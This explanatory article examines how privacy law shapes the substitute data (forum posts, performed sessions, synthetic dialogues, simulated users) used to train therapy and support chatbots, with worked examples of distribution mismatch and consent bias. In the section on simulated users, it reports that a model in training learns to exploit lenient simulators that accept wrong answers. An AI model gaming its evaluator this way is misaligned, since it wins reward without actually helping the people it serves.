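# Privacy rules and substitute training data: whose behavior AI models learn when sensitive conversations are off limits

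## What does a model learn from sensitive conversations, and what can replace them?

Language models learn how to talk with people partly from interaction data, which are records of people's conversations with other people or with systems, such as therapy transcripts and chat logs. These records are hard to get for a chatbot meant to support patients or children. Much of what people tell a therapist is sensitive data, which is personal information, such as health information, that has stricter legal protection than other personal information. Developers instead use substitute data, which is anything that stands in for conversations with the people the model will serve.

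Researchers at Dartmouth College, who began building the therapy chatbot Therabot in 2019, tried three substitutes for patient transcripts. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the project's two founders, described the work in *Generative AI Chatbot Delivers Great Results for Mental Health*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Depresh Mode. The first substitute was posts and replies from online peer-support forums. When someone wrote that they felt depressed and asked what to do, the model trained on these answered (Jacobson was paraphrasing from memory) that it felt depressed every day too and had no energy to get out of bed. The second was psychotherapy training videos. The model trained on those answered "Mm-hm" and, a few turns later, attributed the user's problems to their mother, whom nobody had mentioned. By the team's own count, about one reply in ten was both personal and acceptable.

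So the team wrote the dialogues itself. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours inventing patients and writing the best reply to each, and a second expert reviewed every dialogue. The share of good replies rose to about nine in ten. In the trial that followed, symptoms of depression fell by 51% among users, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The trial compared users with people on a waiting list, so it doesn't show how much of that drop came from the hand-written dialogues.

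Privacy law explains only part of this history. Jacobson gives no legal reason for the team's earlier use of forum data, which was plentiful and easy to get. By 2026 the team had real conversations from its studies but had never trained on them. Michael Heinz, the other founder, gave Valley News (2026) two reasons: every participant would have to consent, and removing names does not stop a reader from identifying someone. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) lists the general obstacles as ethics boards, the US health privacy law HIPAA, and a shortage of annotated clinical dialogue.

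### Three ways to learn from a dialogue

A language model first trains on an enormous amount of text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It picks up the behavior of everyone in that text. Jacobson points out that this includes fictional therapists who have affairs with their clients, and a model would have learned from them regardless of what privacy law allowed. Developers then narrow the model's behavior with three methods, and the model learns from a different person in each.

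One method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The model sees a conversation up to some point and learns to produce the helper's next reply. Training minimizes

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the conversation so far, yₜ is the t-th token of the helper's reply, and π is the probability that the model gives to that token. The client's words sit inside x. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, developers usually mask them, so that the model learns to write responses and not to predict what users will say. The behavior that imitation copies is therefore the helper's. That accounts for Therabot's first failure: on a peer forum, the person in the helper's seat is often depressed as well. The client matters in a less direct way, since the model only learns how to answer the kinds of things that clients in the data happen to bring up.

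Another method is learning from ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sets out the steps. People rank several replies, developers combine the rankings, a second model (the reward model) learns to give any reply a score that fits them, and further training pushes the language model toward replies that score higher. In the most common version, which Lambert derives, the chance that a rater prefers reply a to reply b is

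P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

where r is the reward model's score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Whatever the raters liked is what the score measures, and the client has no say unless the client is also a rater.

It matters who rates a model's replies. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany judge replies to gender-related prompts, then tuned models on one group's ratings at a time. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black raters scored them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White raters did. The effect on the tuned models was measurable but not huge, with differences of 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points between paired groups (female and male, White and Black, liberal and conservative). How disagreement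 among raters was handled seems to have mattered more, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to favor a group's preferences does not fix this.

A model can also learn through practice. It holds a whole conversation with a user, a judge scores the result, and training makes high-scoring conversations more likely. Using real people is expensive, and exposing them to a half-trained model is risky, so the user is normally simulated by a language model instructed to play the client. The client's behavior directly affects this training, because the simulated user's reactions determine which situations the model encounters.

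Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user each copy practiced with, and had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks. Practice with a model that was merely role-playing a user had no detectable effect, with people preferring the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time. Using a larger role-playing model didn't help. When the simulated user was a model trained on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 58% of the time.

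A developer who tested only against the role-player would have seen almost no difference between the two trained assistants, which scored 88.5 and 88.7 points out of 100. Against the partner with real users' habits, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. The tasks were blog posts and personal statements, not therapy, so the gap may be a different size with patients. The better partner also needed a large stock of real users' messages, which developers of patient chatbots lack.

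A simulated partner's errors can add up over a conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove an upper bound on the gap between a model's performance with the simulator and with real people. If the simulator's reactions are off by δ at each of H turns, the bound is proportional to δ · H(H+1)/2, which is 15δ for five turns and 210δ for twenty. The actual gap may be smaller. The paper also reports that simulators that rely on a prompt alone tend to accept wrong answers, and that the model in training learns to exploit this. Similarly, a simulated patient who is grateful for any advice would reward bad advice too.

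### The substitutes, from near to far

The table runs roughly from the substitute closest to the real client to the one furthest away.

| Substitute | Where the client's side comes from | Where the helper's side comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Consented or de-identified records | Real clients who agreed, or whose identifying details someone has removed or altered | Their actual helpers |
| Other populations | Real people in another country, age group or setting | Whoever answered them there |
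| Performed sessions | Actors, volunteers or experts playing a client | A counselor, or another performer |
| Semi-real dialogues | Often a language model | Often a real counselor, sometimes after rewriting |
| Synthetic dialogues | A language model | A language model |
| Simulated users | A language model, reacting live | The model in training |

Therabot's forum posts belong with the data from other populations. Its final training set is closest to a performed session. Experts wrote both parts, so it shows professionals at their best responding to patients as professionals imagine them.

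These categories overlap in practice. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classifies D4, a set of 1,339 Chinese conversations about depression, as crowdsourced. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (2025) classifies it as synthetic, but notes that D4's conversations start from portraits of real individuals. Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Roleplaying with Structure*, cite privacy restrictions as their reason for using machine-written sessions, which they also based on real clients' questionnaires. Unlike wholly invented conversations, such data derive partly from real patients, and the *Comprehensive Review* warns that they may leak real information.

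Simulated users can differ from real ones in something as basic as message length. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model playing a person searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. A classifier told the two apart with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither rewriting the instructions nor adding examples of terse real messages brought that score below 0.85. Hu and colleagues see similar risks in synthetic and simulated mental health data, including that it may not match real clinical populations and may drift toward the norms of whichever culture dominates the generated text.

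### Distribution mismatch

The general name for the problem is distribution mismatch: a difference between the people and situations in the training data and those that the model meets in use. Let x stand for the person and what they have said, and y for the right reply. Training data follow a distribution q, and real use follows a distribution p. Both split into two factors:

q(x, y) = q(x) · q(y | x)

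p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factors q(x) and p(x) describe who turns up and what they say, while q(y | x) and p(y | x) describe how that person should be answered. If p(x) differs from q(x) but the right answers stay the same, the change is a covariate shift, as *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) defines it. Training on students with exam nerves and then serving adults with severe depression is mostly a change of this kind. If p(y | x) differs from q(y | x), the same person with the same words needs a different reply, which is usually called concept shift. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a fitting example: someone who withdraws from social contact may be depressed, grieving, or following their culture's norms about solitude. Raters from one culture could label the withdrawal as a symptom when the people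 using the model would not.

The kind of change a developer faces depends on what x records. If x includes the person's culture, the problem may only be that the data has too few people from that culture. If x is only the text, the same words seem to call for two different replies. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) makes this point about attributes of the people who wrote or labeled a text. Datasets seldom record these attributes, and the standard corrections miss them.

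The standard correction for a change in who appears is reweighting. Each training or test example counts p(x)/q(x) times, so that rare people count for more and common ones for less. Take a model that errs in 5% of conversations with group A and 20% of conversations with group B. Its users are 80% A and 20% B, so the true error rate is

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 20% = 8.0%

Now suppose the developer tests on substitute data that are 98% A and 2% B:

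0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 20% = 5.3%

The model looks a third better than it is, even though every conversation was graded correctly. Weighting group A by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, and group B by 0.20/0.02, or 10, brings the estimate back to 8.0%. But the corrected estimate is sensitive to single errors. A test set of 1,000 conversations includes only 20 from group B, and at a weight of 10, one extra error among them moves the overall figure by one percentage point. The same imbalance affects training, where, without weights, group B makes up 2% of the examples instead of 20%.

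With no examples from group B, the weight would be 0.20 divided by zero. The test gives 5.0%, and the 20% can't be calculated from group A's results. Lin and colleagues therefore assume overlap, meaning that any text that can occur in use must have some chance of occurring in the training data. Problems start well before the count reaches zero, and *KMM-CP* (2026) shows that weights estimated by a classifier can grow without limit as the training data become sparse. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) adds that where q has no examples, q(y | x) has no unique value, so the size of a concept shift there isn't well defined. For this reason, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares right answers only among cases that both datasets could contain.

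Reweighting also does not correct concept shift. Suppose actors play group B in the test, and the model errs with only 10% of them because they explain themselves more clearly than real members of the group do. Even with perfect weights, the estimate is 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 10% = 6.0%, which is too low because it uses the actors' error rate instead of the real group's.

### Two senses of "protected population"

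Group B might be a protected population in either of two senses. Privacy rules restrict what others may do with information about patients and children, while anti-discrimination law protects people from worse treatment on grounds such as race, sex or disability. Some people are protected in both senses, such as a deaf teenager in therapy.

Privacy protection mainly affects q(x), since it can keep a group's conversations out of the training data. Anti-discrimination protection concerns outcomes, such as the gap between 5% and 20%. Neither implies the other. A group protected against discrimination can still be easy to recruit, as when Ali and colleagues found Black and White raters through an ordinary online panel. Patients may be nearly absent from the training data and still get good answers, if the people who replaced them were similar enough in relevant ways. The two protections can also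 conflict. A developer has to know who belongs to group B to calculate its weight or error rate, and a record of someone's disability is itself sensitive data.

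## What do privacy rules forbid, and whose data do they leave?

No major privacy law outright bans training a model on therapy transcripts or children's chats. Each law sets conditions, such as consent or de-identification, and developers can't lawfully train on records that don't meet them. Each law also covers only certain companies, ages or places, so developers can often find similar conversations that the law doesn't cover.

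### Health data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires any use of personal data to have one of the legal bases listed in Article 6. Article 9 also bans the use of especially sensitive data, including data about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Three of these could matter to a company with therapy transcripts: the client gave explicit consent, the client manifestly made the information public, or the company is doing scientific research that EU or national law provides for. Another exception lets a clinic use health data to provide care, but it would be hard to apply to building a commercial chatbot.

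Most of the argument about AI training in Europe concerns Article 6 of the GDPR, especially "legitimate interest", the legal basis companies use when they don't want to ask for consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, sets out the test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A company must name a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the data and has no less intrusive way to pursue that interest, and show that the rights of the people in the data don't outweigh it. Developing a conversational agent to assist users can count as a legitimate interest.

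However, legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions in Article 9, so a company could pass the whole test and still have no right to train on therapy transcripts. The opinion doesn't settle what would give a company that right, because the board left Article 9 data out of the opinion's scope, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

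The same distinction matters for a pending reform. On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed on their position for amending the GDPR, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The German news site KIberblick explains in KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that a new article would let developers process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many already do this, but its legality is disputed. The privacy group noyb condemned the change as "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026). None of it is law yet, and the European Parliament probably won't adopt its own position until February 2027. The new article refers to Article 6, so by itself it would do little for a developer who wants therapy sessions. (The EU also lets developers use some sensitive data to detect bias, but that is no license for general training.)

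The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a developer could also try to anonymize the transcripts. But a transcript is still personal data if someone could identify the client by any means reasonably likely to be used, and replacing names with codes usually isn't enough to make it anonymous. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' negotiating position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymization.

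The EDPB applies a similar standard to the trained model. A model is anonymous only if the chance that anyone could extract training data from it, or that a user could obtain such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Otherwise the GDPR still applies to the model, and a company that deploys another developer's model should check whether that developer trained it lawfully. If the developer used data unlawfully but then made the model anonymous, the board considers that the earlier violation shouldn't affect the model's later operation.

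### Health data in the United States

By contrast, whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the data. It covers most health care providers, health insurers, and the contractors that handle records for them. These organizations can use records for treatment, billing and their own operations without asking the patient. For most other purposes they need the patient's written authorization, although an ethics or privacy board can waive this for research.

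Once an organization de-identifies a record, HIPAA no longer restricts it. There are two routes:

- Under the "safe harbor" route, the organization removes 18 kinds of identifier, among them names, phone numbers, most places smaller than a state, and all dates more exact than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient.
- Under "expert determination", someone with statistical expertise concludes that the risk of identification is very small, and documents why.

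Safe harbor works better for a table of test results than for a conversation. If a client talks about being the only survivor of a well-known accident, the transcript may contain none of the listed identifiers, but any neighbor could still recognize the client. Michael Heinz worried about this with Therabot's conversations. A careful organization would cut or rewrite such passages, or leave the transcript out. That probably removes a larger share of unusual lives than of ordinary ones from the training data, though the size of the effect would depend on how the organization edits.

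HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which are a mental health professional's notes on what was said in a session. They qualify only if the professional keeps them separate from the rest of the patient's record. Diagnoses, treatment plans, medication and summaries of progress don't count. Most uses of the notes by anyone other than their author require the patient's authorization. An exception covers teaching human trainees to counsel under supervision, but it doesn't obviously extend to training a model.

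The strictest HIPAA rule protects the therapist's private reflections more clearly than it protects the conversation. If a therapy platform stores every message between client and therapist in the ordinary record, the messages probably get only the ordinary protection, and the platform can de-identify them without asking anyone. Developers would most like to have these messages because they show both sides of the exchange, turn by turn.

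### Children's data

The main US rule on children's data, known as COPPA, applies to children under 13. It covers commercial services aimed at children and other services whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's information. eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* requires these services to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect, use or disclose a child's personal information, including recordings of the child's voice.

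The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, amended it in 2025. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Parents must now give separate consent before a service discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the FTC's notice, states that disclosing the information "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral. The maker of a homework app therefore needs separate consent from parents before it can give children's chats to an AI lab for training.

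This statement covers only disclosure, so the requirement of separate consent doesn't apply if the app's maker trains its own model on the chats. The maker must still tell the parent how it intends to use the information, then get consent to collect and use it. If those plans change materially, it needs new consent.

Other parts of the rule make it hard to accumulate children's conversations, even with parental consent. A company can keep a child's information only as long as it reasonably needs to for the specific purpose of collecting it, and never indefinitely. Parents can have the information deleted and refuse further use. One exception lets a service accept a child's spoken request without parental consent, but the service must delete the audio immediately after responding. A voice assistant that relies on this exception therefore has no recordings to learn from, however many children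 use it.

COPPA covers only children under 13, so among young people, teenagers are the ones whose conversations a US developer can most easily collect. Their vocabulary and worries are a poor guide to a seven-year-old's.

### China's rules for companion services

China has the most direct rule on training with emotional conversations. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover services, such as AI companions, that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't provide this kind of interaction.

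The December 2025 draft restricted training more than the final text does. Draft Article 15, as translated in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, barred providers from training on "user interaction data or users' sensitive personal information" without the user's separate consent, meaning consent to that particular use. At the time, nearly all Chinese consumer AI products trained on users' data by default and let users opt out. Geopolitechs predicted that the draft would make such data almost impossible to obtain.

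Article 16 of the final version requires separate consent only for interaction data that is also sensitive personal information. This requirement appears in both the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) and the English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). So a provider can still train on ordinary chat under the general rules. Chinese privacy law treats medical information as sensitive, as well as all personal information of children under 14, whose parent or guardian must also consent.

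Under the narrower wording, the provider has to decide which messages count as health information. A message about a diagnosis of depression clearly does, but one about not having slept for a week could be health information or small talk. A cautious provider would filter out anything that resembles illness, leaving training data from the same users when they were feeling better. This would change q(x), the mix in the training data, even if every user stayed in the dataset.

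Article 11 of the measures also requires providers that train on synthetic data to assess its safety. It doesn't require them to check whether the data resembles real users.

### Three meanings of "offshore"

People sometimes say that developers take their data work offshore when they find the rules at home too strict. This can mean three things. A company may store its users' records on servers abroad. It may send the work abroad, for example by having contractors in another country read and rate the records. Or it may use conversations with people who live abroad instead of the people it plans to serve.

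Storing records abroad rarely exempts a company from privacy rules. The GDPR applies to a company established in the EU wherever it processes the data, and to companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. Transferring data out of Europe requires a further justification, such as an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately, or a contract with standard privacy clauses. HIPAA has no general ban on foreign storage, but a US clinic that stores its records in another country is still bound by HIPAA.

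Sending the work abroad changes little legally either. If a contractor in Kenya views a European client's transcript, European regulators treat that as a data transfer, even if the file stays on a server in Frankfurt. A US clinic needs a HIPAA contract with a foreign contractor, just as it would with one in Ohio.

The United States does restrict some exports of health data for national security reasons. A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, limits access to Americans' bulk sensitive data by six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and by people and companies tied to them. For health data, "bulk" means records on more than 10,000 Americans within 12 months. The rule prohibits selling or licensing such data to them, and allows service or employment contracts with them only under set security requirements.

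This rule also covers data that has been de-identified, anonymized or encrypted. For example, a company with de-identified transcripts from 20,000 American therapy clients can't license them to a lab in Beijing, even though HIPAA no longer restricts what the company does with them. It could license them to a lab in London if the contract forbids the lab to pass them on to a country of concern.

Using data about people abroad is where a company can really escape its home rules, depending on where the company is and which rule applies:

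| Rule | Storing records abroad | Sending the work abroad | Using data about people abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Still applies, plus transfer rules | Still applies, plus transfer rules | Still applies to companies established in the EU; generally not to others |
| HIPAA | Still applies | Still applies, through a contract | Usually doesn't apply to records from foreign clinics |
| COPPA | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies to US services; not to foreign services for foreign children |
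| China's measures | Still apply to services for the public in China | Still apply to services for the public in China | Don't apply to services for users outside China |
| US bulk data rule | Restricts access from six countries | Restricts contracts with six countries | Doesn't apply, since it protects only Americans' data |

A Berlin company that records counseling sessions in Brazil must follow both the GDPR and Brazilian law. A Texas company with no European business would have to follow only Brazilian law if it recorded the same sessions. COPPA is stricter with US firms than HIPAA is, because the FTC's guidance applies it to US services that collect information from foreign children. Latham & Watkins thinks China's measures probably don't apply to providers based outside the country.

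The three kinds of offshoring also affect a model differently. Moving a company's servers doesn't change which clients are in the data. Moving the rating work doesn't either, but a model trained on the ratings learns what the foreign raters approve of. Using data about people abroad is the only kind that replaces the clients, and it is the kind privacy law encourages most.

### Who stays in when people have to agree

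Consent rules can change a dataset without moving it anywhere, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse or never answer. If a person of type x agrees with probability c(x), the data follow

q(x) = c(x) · p(x) / C

where p(x) is the mix of people the model will serve and C is the overall consent rate. If everyone is equally likely to agree, c(x) equals C and the mix stays the same, however few people agree. A low consent rate does harm through the mix only when it is also uneven.

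In the earlier example, a model serves 80% group A and 20% group B, with error rates of 5% and 20%. If 90% of group A and 50% of group B consent to share their data, the resulting data are 72 parts A to 10 parts B, so group B makes up 12% instead of 20%. A test on these data would show an error rate of 6.8%, when the true rate is 8.0%. Reweighting corrects this if the developer knows the two consent rates, and if the members of group B who agreed resemble those who didn't. The second condition is hard to check because the developer has no data from the people who refused.

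In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), Aridor, Che and Salz measured the GDPR's effect on data from a company that tracked visitors to travel websites. They compared sites that had to comply with the GDPR with similar sites that did not. The number of visitors the company could observe fell by about 12.5%. The remaining visitors were about 8% easier to follow over time.

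They favor the explanation that some privacy-conscious people used to delete their cookies, so each of them looked like several short-lived visitors. Once these people could opt out, they disappeared from the data, and the remaining records looked more consistent. This is awkward for someone training a model, because the data became smaller and cleaner as they lost a particular kind of person. Travel bookings are very different from therapy, and the figures show only that a consent rule can change who is in a dataset.

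Health research has more direct evidence. De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health Data in Scientific Research*, reviewed 15 studies. When patients had to opt in, 84% agreed on average, and those who agreed were more often male, better educated and better off. In the one study that tried both procedures, 21% of patients opted in, while 95.6% stayed in when they were included unless they opted out.

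A dataset can be much further off when it includes 21% of patients than when it includes 95.6%. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have severe symptoms. If 95.6% of patients stay in, severe cases must make up between 16% and 21% of the data, whoever leaves. If only 21% opt in, severe cases could make up anywhere from zero to 95%. The actual share in the data would surely be less extreme, but the consent rate alone can't rule much out.

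In a 2009 review, *Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational Studies Using Medical Records*, Kho, Duffett and colleagues compared patients who did and didn't take part in 17 studies. The two groups differed in age, sex, health and other respects, but the direction and size of the differences varied between studies. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to measure the bias in each dataset.

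These studies were about consent to reuse medical records, which mostly hold codes and test results. If people were asked to let a commercial chatbot train on everything they told their therapist, agreement might well be rarer and more selective. For children, parents decide, and the method of asking also matters. One consent program told the FTC that when a service offers a credit card check as proof of parenthood, parents use it at most 11% of the time, even when they know the charge will be refunded.

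### How much of the shortage comes from the law?

Even without privacy laws, companies probably wouldn't have transcripts of most therapy, because none were ever made. Therapists have traditionally talked with clients in a closed room and written a short note afterwards. They recorded sessions mainly for training and research, and someone then had to transcribe the recordings.

Several text-based services have trained AI on their transcripts, which typing creates automatically. This is rough evidence that law isn't the main obstacle. Talkspace, a US company that offers therapy by message and video, launched an AI assistant called Tee in June 2026 and says that it drew on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data. A "piece" could be a single message, so we can't tell from that figure how many clients or full conversations the data covers.

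*Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning* (Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparable European case. The researchers trained a model on roughly 90,000 transcripts from ieso, a British service that provides therapy through typed messages. The model labeled what therapists were doing in each message, such as setting an agenda or giving praise, so the researchers could see which activities were associated with better results. It didn't talk to clients, but the project shows that a company under European-style privacy law could assemble a very large set of real sessions and train on it.

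Privacy objections to such projects predate Tee. The New York Times reported in *At Talkspace, Start-Up Culture Collides With Mental Health Concerns* (2020) that two former employees said the company's data scientists had passed common phrases from clients' transcripts to the marketing team. Talkspace disputed this. Under HIPAA, a company doesn't need consent to train on properly de-identified messages, so a client may have agreed to little more than general terms. Someone who accepted those terms to see a therapist might not expect their words to help build a product.

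In 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people by text message, had shared anonymized conversations with Loris, a company it had created, which used them to develop customer service software. The charity said that texters had consented through its terms of service, which they received as a link. Critics replied that a person in a suicidal crisis doesn't read terms of service. The charity ended the arrangement within days because of public anger, though no regulator had ordered it to.

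General-purpose chatbots weaken the legal explanation further. People tell them about panic attacks and divorces too, and HIPAA doesn't normally apply, because the company is not their health care provider. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the privacy policies of six large US developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. These companies have real conversations about distress, but the replies come from a chatbot instead of a therapist, so a model that imitates them learns how an earlier model responded.

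Privacy law seems to matter most to people outside the companies that hold transcripts. A university team or small startup can't just copy Talkspace's messages, and it would need consent or de-identification to get comparable ones from a clinic. Even when the law allows sharing, a company with a valuable collection has commercial reasons not to share it. So the law probably affects who can use transcripts more than whether they exist, and developers without access are the most likely to turn to substitutes.

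Real sessions from a text-based service also have a distribution mismatch. They come from people who chose to type to a therapist, could pay or had insurance that covered it, and were well enough to keep writing. A model trained on these sessions learns from real clients, but the data may include few people who were too ill to write messages or who would only have talked to a therapist in person.

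## Which other people supply the conversations?

A developer who can't get real sessions can pay other people to talk, or collect conversations that people performed for some other reason. Few of these people resemble the ones the model will serve, and the finished dataset often doesn't record who they were.

### A chat worker in Nairobi

Michael Geoffrey Asia trained as an air cargo agent in Kenya but couldn't find a job in aviation, so he went to work labeling data for the outsourcing company Sama. The pay didn't cover his family's needs, and he also became a "chat moderator" for New Media Services. *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025) describes how he worked from a single room in Nairobi, writing romantic and sexual messages to paying customers under invented identities. On the same day, he might play both Jessica, a Californian college student who was 24 and lesbian, and Joe,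 a gay Floridian who was 30.

He usually had three to five profiles open at once. Other workers used the same profiles on other shifts, so he had to read the earlier messages and continue in the same voice. He earned five cents for each message that reached a minimum length. The company tracked his output, his speed and how engaged the customers were. It also forbade him to tell customers anything true about himself.

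All of this is first-hand testimony, which Asia supports with screenshots and interviews with seven colleagues. He thought the company was probably using the chats to train AI companions, but this is only his suspicion. He says the company recorded every message and tracked which words and tone worked best. But a business that pays by the message has to keep records anyway, so this doesn't show that anyone trained a model on them.

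He considered a second explanation, that customers believed they had bought an AI companion and he was impersonating it. Some did ask whether he was real. The company never told him whether either explanation was right. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* is less careful, introducing him as "the human labor behind AI sex bots". It does describe his belief that the customers were in the United States as a suspicion.

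If someone trained a model to imitate these chats, it would learn to produce Jessica's lines. A straight Kenyan man wrote them, and he says he had no idea what many of these customers wanted. The model would therefore learn his guesses at how a Californian student flirts with women, along with those of everyone else who had worked the same profile. The customers were real, and they told him about their divorces and their fear of dying alone. But Jessica didn't exist, and they might have said other things to a real student from California or to a man in Nairobi.

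No single demographic label fits such a record. None of the people who wrote it match the label "Woman, 24, California". "Man, Kenya" is accurate for one writer but misleading about the text, because his job was to avoid sounding like himself.

Nothing in the testimony suggests that this work went to Nairobi because of privacy law. Asia describes low pay and a shortage of other jobs, which would make it cheap to hire people there whatever the law required.

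### Three datasets of human conversation

Researchers who build or test support chatbots often rely on a few public datasets. Three of them matter here because researchers use them as examples of how people really talk:

| Dataset | Who plays the client | Who plays the helper | Why they were talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Crowdworkers with problems of their own | Crowdworkers who passed a tutorial | A paid research task |
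| AnnoMI | People demonstrating a client | People demonstrating a counselor | To teach a counseling method |
| RealCBT | People in public therapy videos, possibly acting | Counselors in the same videos | To make a video, often for unstated reasons |

To build ESConv, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, paid crowdworkers, who do small tasks online, to be both the help-seekers and the supporters. The help-seekers talked about their own troubles, and in 75% of the conversations the trouble was a current one. The supporters first studied eight kinds of reply, such as asking a question, reflecting a feeling or sharing an experience of their own. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed this training. The paper's totals imply that 103 people gave support in some conversations and sought it in others.

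The researchers collected 2,472 conversations and kept 1,053. They dropped conversations that the help-seeker didn't finish or that had fewer than 16 messages, then applied several quality criteria. One criterion was that the help-seeker felt better afterwards, but a conversation that failed only this one could still pass. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) count 1,300 conversations in the version of the dataset they used for *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*.

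In the conversations that remained after filtering, the help-seekers' average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a five-point scale. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the supporters were effective, but some of the drop must come from the filtering, and the data doesn't show how much. The filtering also removed people who gave up halfway, whom a support chatbot will meet.

Help-seekers had to choose their problem from five options: ongoing depression, a job crisis, a breakup, trouble with friends, or academic pressure. Someone who was hearing voices or living with a violent partner had no option that fit. The main text doesn't give the workers' ages or countries, so it doesn't show whether they resemble the users of any particular chatbot.

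The supporters weren't therapists either. Gong and colleagues call them "trained peer supporters", while *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional support systems, describes them more exactly as "trained crowd workers acting as supporters". Liu and colleagues left out a skill called challenging, in which a counselor points out a client's irrational beliefs, because they thought it too difficult for an average person. Supporters could share their own experiences (the paper's example is "I feel the same way!"), and this made up 9.4% of their messages.

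A model picks up these habits. Liu and colleagues trained a small chatbot on ESConv and found that it used the eight kinds of reply in much the same proportions as the crowdworkers, and at similar points in the conversation. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the trained version 73 times and the untrained version 20 times. So the crowdworkers' example helped, at least for a small model from 2021. But a chatbot that learns to say it feels the same way is claiming an experience it probably never had.

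AnnoMI contains demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a method in which the counselor draws out the client's own reasons to change. *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023) gives privacy as a reason for using demonstrations instead of real sessions, which are scarce and hard to share because of legal and ethical restrictions. This is a fairly direct case of privacy rules changing who is in the data.

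The researchers found 346 suitable videos on YouTube and Vimeo and got permission to use 119, from which they took 133 conversations. Professionals and health organizations had uploaded the videos as examples of good or bad technique. Of the conversations, 110 show good technique and 23 show bad, partly because the owners of bad examples were less likely to reply or give permission. Requiring consent can therefore change the mix of examples in a dataset even when the clients are acting.

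The most common topics are drinking (21% of conversations) and smoking (16%). Neither depression nor anxiety is among the top ten. The larger gap is the lack of clients whose sessions weren't meant to demonstrate anything. A performer who knows that a video demonstrates good technique may well respond as if the technique works. In the examples of good counseling, 25% of the client's turns lean toward change and 11% against it, compared with 17% and 15% in the bad examples. The script could explain this difference, although good counseling might produce the same one with real clients.

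The researchers asked the ten therapists who had labeled the transcripts whether the conversations seemed realistic. Of the six who answered, five at least somewhat agreed that the counselors' side did, and four said the same about the clients' side. The paper concludes that AnnoMI captures real motivational interviewing well enough. Six people are too few to support that conclusion firmly, and they had more doubts about the clients, who matter most to anyone building a simulated patient.

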